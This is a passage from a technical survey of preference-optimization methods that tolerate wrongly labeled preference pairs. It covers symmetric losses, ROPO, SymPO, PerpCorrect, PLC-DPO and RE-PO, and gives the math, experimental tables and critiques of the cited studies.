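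Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair, unlike using a single known rate, can mistake a real preference for labeling error. If annotators often choose the shorter response, they may be making mistakes on long ones, or they may really prefer brevity. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone, and once the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, training reverses the annotators' choice in either case.

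## Losses that tolerate wrong labels without knowing the rate

The corrected losses all need a flip rate, whether the developer assumes one or a second model estimates it. For uniform noise, some losses make that number unnecessary. They satisfy the symmetric condition

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

where K is any constant. If random flips reverse a share ε of the labels, a pair whose true label gives margin z has an average loss of

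(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)]

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

When the loss is symmetric and the flip rate ε is below one half, the expected loss on noisy labels is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The model with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest on noisy ones, whatever the flip rate within that range. Backward correction doesn't change which model this is, because it only rescales and shifts a symmetric loss.

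DPO's logistic loss fails the condition: ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 at z = 0 and 5.01 at z = 5. Three losses that satisfy it are:

- the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the margin grows
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere
- the unhinged loss, 1 − z, a straight line with no lower limit

The sigmoid loss is also the limit of the forward-corrected loss, apart from scale and a constant, as the assumed flip rate approaches one half. A developer who deliberately overestimates the flip rate in unbiased DPO is therefore moving toward a symmetric loss.

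### From counting mistakes to the unhinged loss

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved the result for the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. That loss is hard to minimize, so they checked whether its usual convex replacements also tolerate uniform noise. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses do not, but the squared loss does for linear classifiers, because flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the best weights by 1 − 2ε and leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged.

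Flipped labels can make the logistic loss misclassify a point even in a simple example with three points on a line. The points 5 and 10 belong to one class and 11 to the other, and the classifier learns only the cutoff between the classes. With clean labels, minimizing the logistic loss puts the cutoff at 10.51. With 30% of labels flipped, the cutoff moves to 9.86, so the point at 10 is misclassified.

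Manwani and Sastry also trained linear classifiers on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, logistic regression fell from 98.7% accuracy to 90.1%, while least squares, which minimizes the squared loss, fell from 92.7% to 90.1%. The squared loss was therefore more tolerant of the noise but no more accurate under it. An algorithm that minimized the 0–1 loss directly fell only from 97.5% to 97.1%.

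*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) introduced the general condition for two classes, according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026). *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) then proved a converse, that the loss must be symmetric if uniform label flips never change which of two models has the lower average loss, even when the models' scores are partly random.

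They also proved that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with this strong form of robustness, up to scale and a constant. Under the symmetric condition, ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z). If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line.

The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. Because it keeps falling as the margin grows, gains on correctly ranked examples can offset large penalties on mislabeled ones. The scores must be limited, or the loss can fall forever. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested it on a dataset that Long and Servedio had designed to make convex losses fail. With 800 training examples and 40% of labels flipped, a linear classifier had an average error rate of 42% when trained with the hinge loss and zero when trained with the unhinged loss.

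These failures depend on a restricted model. Van Rooyen and colleagues also showed that if a model can represent any scoring function and has unlimited data, uniform flips do not change its classifications under any "classification-calibrated" loss, meaning one whose best solution always picks the more probable label. DPO's logistic loss is classification-calibrated.

Strong regularization can also make an ordinary loss robust. It keeps margins close to zero, where a smooth convex loss is nearly linear and so behaves like the unhinged loss. DPO starts in this region because the model initially equals the reference model, which makes every margin zero. Yet Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularization did not protect DPO from noise. A likely reason is that a classifier makes the same predictions when its scores shrink, since only their signs matter, whereas a language model with tiny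 margins has hardly changed from its starting point.

### Slow fitting and generalized cross-entropy

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extended the condition to many classes by requiring the losses for all possible labels to add up to a constant. With k classes, uniform noise is then harmless at rates below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten classes. Mean absolute error meets this condition, but cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss, does not. For two classes, mean absolute error is twice the sigmoid loss.

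A weaker guarantee holds for noise that varies between examples. With two classes, each example's loss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that its label is flipped, so an example with a 45% flip rate gets a tenth of its normal weight. If some model has zero loss on clean labels, it is still the best model under the noisy ones. Otherwise, the clean loss of the model chosen on noisy data is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the minimum, where ε_max is the highest flip rate in the data, which gives a limit of five times the minimum when that rate is 40%.

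Networks train slowly with mean absolute error. If the network gives the recorded label probability p, the gradient weight is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for mean absolute error. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 1%, so its first updates with mean absolute error are about a hundredth as strong as with cross-entropy. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, networks trained with mean absolute error resisted noise in the 2017 experiments but often did worse on clean data than those trained with cross-entropy.

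Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018, generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error. Its gradient weight is p^q(1 − p), so a smaller q speeds up learning on examples the network gets wrong. Only q = 1 satisfies the symmetric condition exactly.

Mean absolute error may appear robust partly because networks train poorly with it. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2022) trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with up to 50% label noise. Networks trained with mean absolute error from a random start kept high accuracy on clean test images. Networks first fitted to the noisy labels with cross-entropy, then trained with mean absolute error, stayed overfitted and reached a lower training loss than the randomly started ones.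 The randomly started networks had therefore got stuck before reaching the minimum, while the theorems apply to models that reach it.

### What the theory implies for DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that three popular alignment methods differ mainly in which classification loss they apply to the margin z. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss (z − 1)² and SLiC the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). Any convex function that slopes downward at z = 0 gives another such method. In a summarization task, the variants performed about equally well once Tang and colleagues tuned β for each.

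Van Rooyen and colleagues' result implies that the unhinged loss is the only member of this convex family with the strong form of robustness. The other losses still differ in how they respond to flipped labels. Suppose one response is certainly better and 20% of labels are flipped at random. For a fully flexible model, DPO, IPO and SLiC all still rank the pair correctly, but the best margin drops from infinity to 1.39 under DPO and from 1 to 0.6 under IPO. It stays at 1 under SLiC because the hinge loss satisfies the symmetric condition between −1 and 1.

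The older theory favors IPO for restricted models, because IPO's squared loss tolerates uniform label flips in linear classifiers. The evidence from language models is mixed. Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets, with and without flipping 40% of the labels. The flips hurt IPO less than DPO in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three. The theorem for linear classifiers is probably a poor guide to how networks this flexible behave.

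Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, σ(−z)², which earlier researchers had found robust to outliers. It isn't convex, although they list it as such, because it is bounded and not constant. Its shape is closer to the sigmoid loss than to DPO's, but like DPO's it isn't symmetric.

### The ROPO loss

Liang and colleagues moved outside the convex family by adding a sigmoid loss to DPO:

[4α / (1 + α)²] × [log(1 + e^(−z)) + ασ(−z)]

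They derived the loss from its gradient, looking for a weight that falls when the model strongly disagrees with a label. The factor in front sets the largest weight to about 1. They used α = 14, so the sigmoid part counts 14 times as much as the DPO part. For two classes, the loss has the same form as symmetric cross-entropy, a 2019 loss for image classifiers. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe symmetric cross-entropy as cross-entropy plus a multiple of mean absolute error.

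The table compares how strongly each loss pushes up a pair's margin. Only the ratios within a row matter, because a developer can rescale any loss through the learning rate.

| Gradient weight | z = −6 | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Unhinged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
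| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses limit the damage from wrong labels by nearly ignoring badly misranked pairs. The unhinged loss instead continues to train the model on pairs it already ranks as labeled, which are more likely to have correct labels. ROPO always keeps about a quarter of its maximum weight on misranked pairs, so the model can still learn from a correct label to which it initially gives a very low probability.

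The full ROPO method also filters out suspect pairs, but Liang and colleagues tested the loss alone with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. With no added noise, its win rate was 89.2%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 86.3%, compared with DPO's 82.7%. The small drop on cleaner data and the larger gain on noisy data are what one would expect from the older work on robust losses.

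### SymPO and its guarantees

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the logistic part altogether. Its method, symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), applies a symmetric loss to the DPO margin. Co-author Masashi Sugiyama had also co-written a 2019 paper on symmetric losses for corrupted labels.

They first dealt with asymmetric noise, where the error rate depends on whether the first or second response is better. Like Liang and colleagues, they reduced it to uniform noise by shuffling the order of the responses, which leaves the loss unchanged. The uniform rate is the average of the two error rates, weighted by how often each position holds the better response. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel none of those but half of the rest, the uniform rate is 10%.

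Shuffling the order of the responses works for a bias toward a position but not for a bias toward something in the responses themselves. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model, and shuffling cannot hide which model wrote an answer. Suppose 40% of people prefer GPT-4's answer to some prompt, and annotators misreport 40% of the preferences for the other answer. GPT-4 then wins 40% + 0.4 × 60%, or 64%, of the recorded comparisons. Most labels favor GPT-4's answer even though most people prefer the other one and the average flip rate is only 24%.

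Correct classification improves the language model because, in the exact solution behind DPO, responses with higher learned rewards get larger boosts in probability. If the learned rewards rank responses correctly, training moves probability from worse responses to better ones, which raises the average true reward.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give each of three responses, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 10, so its average reward is 3.7. A reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 ranks them correctly but scores the best one too low. With β = 1, training on these scores still raises the average true reward to 6.9.

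The proof requires the learned ranking to be correct for every pair of responses, and it guarantees only an improvement over the reference model, not over DPO. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that every classification-calibrated loss learns the correct ranking from clean labels. With unlimited data and a flexible model, DPO would therefore rank responses correctly too, even after uniform flips. Olmin and Lindsten make the same point about classifiers and conclude that the theory is no reason to expect a robust loss to be more accurate. Any advantage of SymPO over DPO must come from how the losses behave with limited data and imperfect training.

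A symmetric loss also discards the size of the reward. Liang and colleagues proved that if more than half of people prefer a response, the sigmoid loss trains the model to treat that preference as certain, whether the share is 51% or 99%. The size of the reward is supposed to determine how far the model moves from its reference, so without it, near-ties can change the model as much as clear wins. Liang and colleagues kept a little of the DPO loss partly for this reason, suggesting that softer preferences might protect minority views.

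DPO can recover reward sizes, but only from clean labels. If 20% of the labels are randomly flipped, it learns a 90% preference as 74%. A developer who knows the flip rate could calculate the original preference, but no similar calculation can recover reward sizes after training with a symmetric loss.

### The SymPO experiments

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models to pick the larger of two handwritten MNIST digits. They drew the labels for 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley-Terry model, using the digit as the reward, and then flipped some at random. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of the labels favor the smaller digit even before the flips. The table gives accuracy on test pairs after 100 passes through the training data, averaged over five runs.

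| Accuracy (%), by share of labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses were much more robust than the logistic and hinge losses, as the older work predicted, but each still lost more than 20 points at 40% noise. This is consistent with their guarantee, which holds only for unlimited data. The unhinged loss has the same guarantee and is the easiest to analyze, but it fitted poorly even without added flips, probably because it puts too much weight on widening the margins of easy pairs such as 0 and 9.

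The ramp and sigmoid losses did not show the slow fitting known from mean absolute error, and they beat the logistic loss even when no extra labels were flipped. The number of classes may explain this. With 100 classes, a new network's updates under mean absolute error are about a hundredth as strong as under cross-entropy. With two classes, as in preference training, each label starts at a probability of about 50%, so the updates are half as strong and training begins where the sigmoid loss has its largest gradient.

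The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data (HH) or UltraFeedback. Nishimori and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it for one pass on the preference pairs with β = 0.1. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true rate of added label flips. They used ROPO's loss without the rest of its method. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each new response was more helpful than a reference response.

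| Win rate (%), by share of labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO loss | SymPO, ramp | SymPO, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
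| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid version beat DPO at every noise level on both datasets, but only part of its advantage comes from tolerating the added flips. On UltraFeedback, it led by 3.0 points with no added flips and by 5.2 points at 40%. On the dialogue data, the lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. Errors already in the datasets could explain some of the initial lead, but the sigmoid loss may also suit this training setup better.

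The differences are also much smaller than on MNIST. One pass through the data gives a model little opportunity to memorize wrong labels, so they hurt DPO less. The ten random seeds varied only the generated responses, not the training, and the win rates still had standard deviations of one to two points. The ROPO loss and the sigmoid loss were statistically indistinguishable in most settings, as expected, since the ROPO loss is mostly a sigmoid loss.

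Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO here, although it had large gains in Wang and colleagues' experiments with random flips. The appendix's formula for robust DPO appears to have the wrong sign on the second term, so it adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. That would make it a rescaled version of conservative DPO. If the code contained the same mistake, the result provides little evidence about robust DPO.

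Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires unlimited data and assumes that the chance of an error does not depend on the responses. They note that real annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses. Under a symmetric loss, such pairs mostly count for less in training, provided their flip rates stay below one half. Errors that favor one kind of response are more dangerous because they can raise the flip rate above one half for whole groups of pairs. Both experiments used only random flips, so they did not test SymPO against biases such as the preference for shorter responses that lowered DPO's score by almost twelve points in Cho and colleagues' study.

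## Finding wrong preference labels and removing or flipping them

Robust losses limit the harm from wrong labels but leave them in the training data. Other methods try to identify the wrong labels so that developers can drop, flip or discount them. Most rely on an observation about how neural networks learn.

### Networks learn regular examples first

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones and found that standard networks could still fit the training set almost perfectly. Random labels follow no pattern, so the networks must have memorized them. In the same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly wrong labels first learn patterns that many examples share and memorize the exceptions later. Accuracy on clean test data therefore rises early in training and then falls.

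DPO can behave the same way. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on preferences between summaries and compared the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. With no added flips, DPO's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 53.6% after two. With 20% of labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three.

For part of training, then, examples with wrong labels tend to have higher losses than the rest. Small-loss selection therefore keeps the examples with the lowest current loss and drops or down-weights the others. DPO's loss always falls as the margin z grows, so with preference pairs the filter drops those with the lowest margins, where the model disagrees most with the annotator.

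### Co-teaching and DivideMix

A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias. Once it has learned a wrong label, its loss on that example is low, so it keeps the example and learns the mistake more firmly.

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks with different random starting weights:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every example in a small batch.
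2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

At first the networks keep every example. Over the early epochs, the share they keep shrinks to one minus the estimated noise rate, so that they drop suspect examples before memorizing them. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so a wrong label that one has memorized may still have a high loss in the other. This protection weakens as the networks become more alike, and it does little against errors that both learn easily, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

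DivideMix, a 2020 method from Li, Socher and Hoi, relabels suspect examples instead of dropping them. It trains two networks, starting with a short warm-up on all the data. It then fits two bell curves to each network's losses and calculates the probability that each example belongs to the low-loss group. Each network trains on the split the other produced. If a label is probably wrong, DivideMix replaces it with a guess based on both networks' predictions. If the label is probably right, DivideMix blends it with the network's own prediction.

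Relabeling should be easier for preferences than for images. A wrong preference label leaves only the opposite preference or a tie, while a wrong label in a ten-class image problem leaves nine candidates. But flipping requires more accurate detection than dropping. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have wrong labels, and a filter flags 40 pairs, 33 of them correctly. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 60 pairs with 7 errors, or about 12%. Flipping them leaves 100 pairs with 14 errors: the 7 that the filter missed and 7 that flipping introduced. If fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping adds more errors than it removes. Dropping still lowers the error rate as long as flagged labels are wrong more often than average.

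### Dropping pairs

Liang and colleagues' full method, ROPO, applies small-loss selection with a single model and no clean data. It alternates between training and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, which may be valuable even if the label is wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination. For each dropped pair, ROPO has the model write new responses, pairs them with the two original ones, and always labels the original as better. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data. These labels assume that the original responses are better than the model's, which becomes more doubtful as the model improves.

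In the UltraFeedback test with 40% random flips, ROPO's loss alone beat DPO's win rate by almost four points, and the full method beat it by five. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, filtering added 1.7 points at 40% noise and 0.6 at 20%, less than the loss did, although they call filtering the most effective part of ROPO. The newly written pairs raised the win rate by 1.6 points with no added flips but lowered it by 0.4 points at 40%.

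The training loss also affects how well the filter works. After training with DPO, about 34% of the summary pairs in the highest-loss 20% had flipped labels, compared with 60% after training with ROPO. Liang and colleagues argue that their ROPO loss is better at telling wrong labels from right ones. But both losses fall steadily as the margin grows, so they rank the pairs in the same order for any given model, and the difference must come from training. DPO's updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and these updates reduce the high loss that was evidence of a wrong label. With DPO, the gap in loss between correct and flipped pairs narrowed during training, as expected from the older work on memorization.

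*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-network idea to reward models. Its method, collaborative reward modeling, sorts the preference pairs from largest to smallest margin at the start of each epoch. In each batch, each of two reward models selects the 70% or 80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. *TREND* (2025) uses a similar exchange among three reward networks.

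Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| RewardBench accuracy (%), by share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model, sorting but no filter | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
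| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Two models that filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Two models that filter for each other, with sorting | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The version without sorting is close to co-teaching and beats the ordinary reward model by about eight points at every noise level. An ensemble of two independently trained reward models scored only 68.8%, so adding a second model does not by itself explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also applied the full method to DPO and compared it with ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. After training with 40% of the labels flipped, the full method won 51% of comparisons and lost 14%. With no added flips, it won 34% and lost 28%.

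The method can run without clean data, but it needs a rough estimate of the noise rate to set how many pairs to drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating this rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the pairs.

It is unclear why sorting and filtering work well together. If the batches follow the sorted order, most flipped pairs end up in the last batches. A filter that drops 20% or 30% of every batch then keeps most of those pairs and discards many correct ones from the early batches. Some of the gain probably comes from the training order rather than from removing wrong labels.

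### Flipping pairs

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), detect suspect pairs and then reverse their labels. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. For each pair, it calculates

d = log perplexity(better) − log perplexity(worse)

A high d means that the model finds the supposedly better response less likely, which suggests a wrong label. An untuned model is no use for this, because its values of d for correct and wrong labels overlap almost completely. PerpCorrect therefore starts from a small set of pairs with trusted labels:

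1. Train a copy of the language model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs.
2. Calculate d for every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.
3. Add the pairs with the lowest d as they are and those with the highest d after flipping them. Retrain the copy and repeat, adding 2% more of the dataset each round.
4. Flip every pair whose d lies above the point where the two curves cross, then train the final model on the result.

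The published pseudocode reverses the last comparison, so it would flip the labels of pairs with low d. This contradicts the definition and is presumably a misprint.

PerpCorrect resembles DivideMix but uses clean pairs where DivideMix uses a second network. Kong and colleagues tested it with 10% to 40% of preference labels randomly flipped. On Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with better preferred responses, Llama-2-7B reached a reward accuracy of 97.5% with PerpCorrect and 92.5% with DPO at 10% noise, and 94.9% and 53.2% at 40% noise. On OpenAssistant, a more varied dataset, the smaller model phi-2 reached 68.5% with PerpCorrect and 52.4% with DPO at 40% noise.

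The gain of almost 42 points on Golden HH reflects DPO's collapse more than the value of finding individual errors. Robust DPO, which corrects for the overall flip rate without identifying any wrong label, reached 90.5% in the same test. Wrong labels also seem easy to detect in this dataset. With only 10 clean pairs, PerpCorrect reached 81.4% at 40% noise, and accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 pairs. The whole procedure took about 24 hours, twice as long as ordinary training.

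Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do without clean pairs and make the correction during training. The first 7% of training is ordinary DPO. After that, the method compares each pair's margin with a running average:

s = (z − running mean) / running standard deviation

It then gives the pair three scores, one for each possible state of its label:

- clean: log p₁ + s/τ₁
- flipped: log p₂ − s/τ₁
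- tied: log p₃ − |s|/τ₂

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the margin counts. A softmax turns the scores into weights q that add up to one, and the corrected loss is

q_clean ℓ(z) + q_flip ℓ(−z) + q_tie log(1 + e^|z|)

The last term is smallest at z = 0, so it discourages the model from strongly preferring either response in a tied pair. When no state has a clearly larger weight than the others, the pair gets mostly the ordinary DPO loss. With equal starting weights and τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, a pair two standard deviations below the mean gets a flip weight of 96%. A pair exactly at the mean gets a weight of one third for each state and trains with ordinary DPO.

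Because each pair is compared with the average margin, a pair can look suspect even when the model agrees with its label. The flip weights are therefore too high to use as error rates. The average flip weight was 0.27 when Cho, Ahn and Yun flipped 5% of labels and 0.47 when they flipped 30%. They warn against treating the weights as a judgment on the data.

In an ablation on UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no added flips, PLC-DPO won 59.0% of comparisons against DPO. Removing the flipped state lowered the win rate to 51.6%, and removing the tied state lowered it to 57.6%. The tied state matters more when the data contains many ties. After Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally good responses, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data.

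### Estimating each annotator's reliability

An older line of research is about identifying which annotators make the errors. In 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated doctors' error rates when several doctors had assessed the same patients and the right answers were unknown. They used expectation-maximization, which alternates between calculating how probable each answer is for each patient, given the doctors' estimated error rates, and updating those rates by comparing each doctor's answers with the probabilities. The answers of a doctor who often disagrees with reliable colleagues gradually count for less. In 2013, Chen and colleagues combined this approach with the Bradley-Terry model to rank items from crowd workers' comparisons.

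Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply expectation-maximization to language models. Their method needs no clean data and does not need several people to label the same pair, because it compares each annotator with the language model being trained. If ρ is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that a label is correct is

w = ρσ(z) / [ρσ(z) + (1 − ρ)σ(−z)]

Suppose the model gives the recorded winner only a 20% chance of being the better response. The label is still 69% likely to be correct if the annotator is right 90% of the time, but only 27% likely if the annotator is right 60% of the time. RE-PO uses this probability, w, to weight the losses for the recorded and flipped labels, training on wℓ(z) + (1 − w)ℓ(−z). It also moves ρ, its estimate of the annotator's reliability, towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

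Cao and colleagues write that a w near zero reverses the direction of training. The gradient shows otherwise. The strength with which this loss pushes up the margin is

w − σ(z) = (2ρ − 1)σ(z)σ(−z) / [ρσ(z) + (1 − ρ)σ(−z)]

This is positive whenever ρ is above one half, so a suspect pair has less influence on training but still pushes the model in the same direction. It is also exactly the gradient of forward correction with a flip rate of 1 − ρ. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no record of who labeled which pair and treated all labels as coming from one "virtual annotator". In that case, RE-PO applied to DPO is the same as Wang and colleagues' unbiased DPO, except that RE-PO learns the flip rate during training.

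Those experiments used data based on UltraFeedback, with no added flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. The seven-point gain depended on a starting reliability of 0.9, as starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. A gain of about three points may be more typical.

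RE-PO estimates a separate reliability for each annotator, which a single flip rate cannot reproduce. Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, which records the choices of 227 annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B. Most annotators had an estimated reliability close to 1, but a minority scored much lower. These annotators may have been careless or may have had different values from the majority, and neither RE-PO nor flipping-aware DPO can distinguish between the two.

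### Confirmation bias

The reward-model experiment supports the older warning about models that judge their own labels. A single model that filtered pairs by its own loss did worse than one that sorted the pairs but filtered none. PLC-DPO also depends on its warm-up and its rule that leaves uncertain pairs to ordinary DPO. Without them, its win rate in the ablation fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO.

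With those precautions, self-judgment worked reasonably well on random errors. After Cho, Ahn and Yun flipped 20% of labels, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up to 30% of training left this figure almost unchanged but raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. On unaltered pairs, the flip weight also predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label. That reward model was not used in training, but it also judged most of the win rates, so its agreement with the flip weight is not fully independent evidence.

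Random flips are the easiest case because they give the model no consistent wrong pattern to learn. If the labels favor short answers, a model will learn that preference during the warm-up, and correct labels that favor longer answers will then look like errors. A second model trained on the same labels will probably learn the same bias. PerpCorrect is partly protected because it makes its first judgments with a model trained only on 50 clean pairs, although so few pairs cannot represent every kind of prompt. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar weakness when most annotators share a bias.

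### Rare examples and short training

Small-loss selection can also discard correct labels on unusual examples, which models learn slowly. The risk is greatest when a method drops a fixed share of a dataset that contains few errors. Cho, Ahn and Yun compared several methods on two relatively clean datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement.

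| Win rate against DPO (%), by share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Nectar, PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Nectar, RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| ORPO-mix, ROPO | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ORPO-mix, RE-PO | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

ROPO did very badly on Nectar without added flips but nearly matched PLC-DPO at 30%. This fits the warning about dropping too much from clean data. But the pairs that ROPO adds could also have caused the poor result, and ROPO had no such problem on ORPO-mix. RE-PO beat DPO only on Nectar with 30% flips and did worse in the other five comparisons, whereas Cao and colleagues found gains in their own experiments.

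Zhang and colleagues found that dropping too much data lowered accuracy even when many labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.2% to 71.5% when the models dropped 40% of each batch instead of 30%. A model can lose an uncommon but valid preference without any visible change in average scores like these. A high loss may also mean that an example is correctly labeled but too difficult for the model, which is a separate reason to drop it.

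The older methods were designed for training over many epochs, whereas preference training often lasts only one. A single epoch helps detection because the model computes the loss on each pair before training on it, so a low loss cannot mean that it has memorized that pair's label. But DPO starts with every margin at zero, so the first losses contain no information about which labels are wrong. In Cho, Ahn and Yun's runs, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, so most wrong labels in that part of the data had their full effect.

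Even so, short training can separate right from wrong labels fairly well. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models for two epochs with 40% of labels flipped. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had wrong labels under ordinary training and 83% under the collaborative method. Flipping the labels of these pairs would remove more errors than it adds, because more than half are wrong. It would add more errors than it removes for DPO on summaries, where the figure was 34%.

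## Giving misranked pairs more weight or less

Small-loss selection drops the pairs that a model ranks against their labels. Object detection researchers had great success doing the reverse, training on the examples the model got most wrong. Both approaches have been used in preference training, and which one helps depends largely on how many of the misranked pairs are mislabeled.

### Hard-example mining and focal loss

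Object detectors train on far more background than objects. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at around 70 to 1 for detectors that first narrow down the candidate regions and as high as 100,000 to 1 for those that scan the whole image. Their method changes each training step:

1. Compute the loss on every candidate region in two images, about 4,000 regions in all.
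2. Sort the regions by loss. Where two overlap heavily, keep only the one with the higher loss.
3. Train on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

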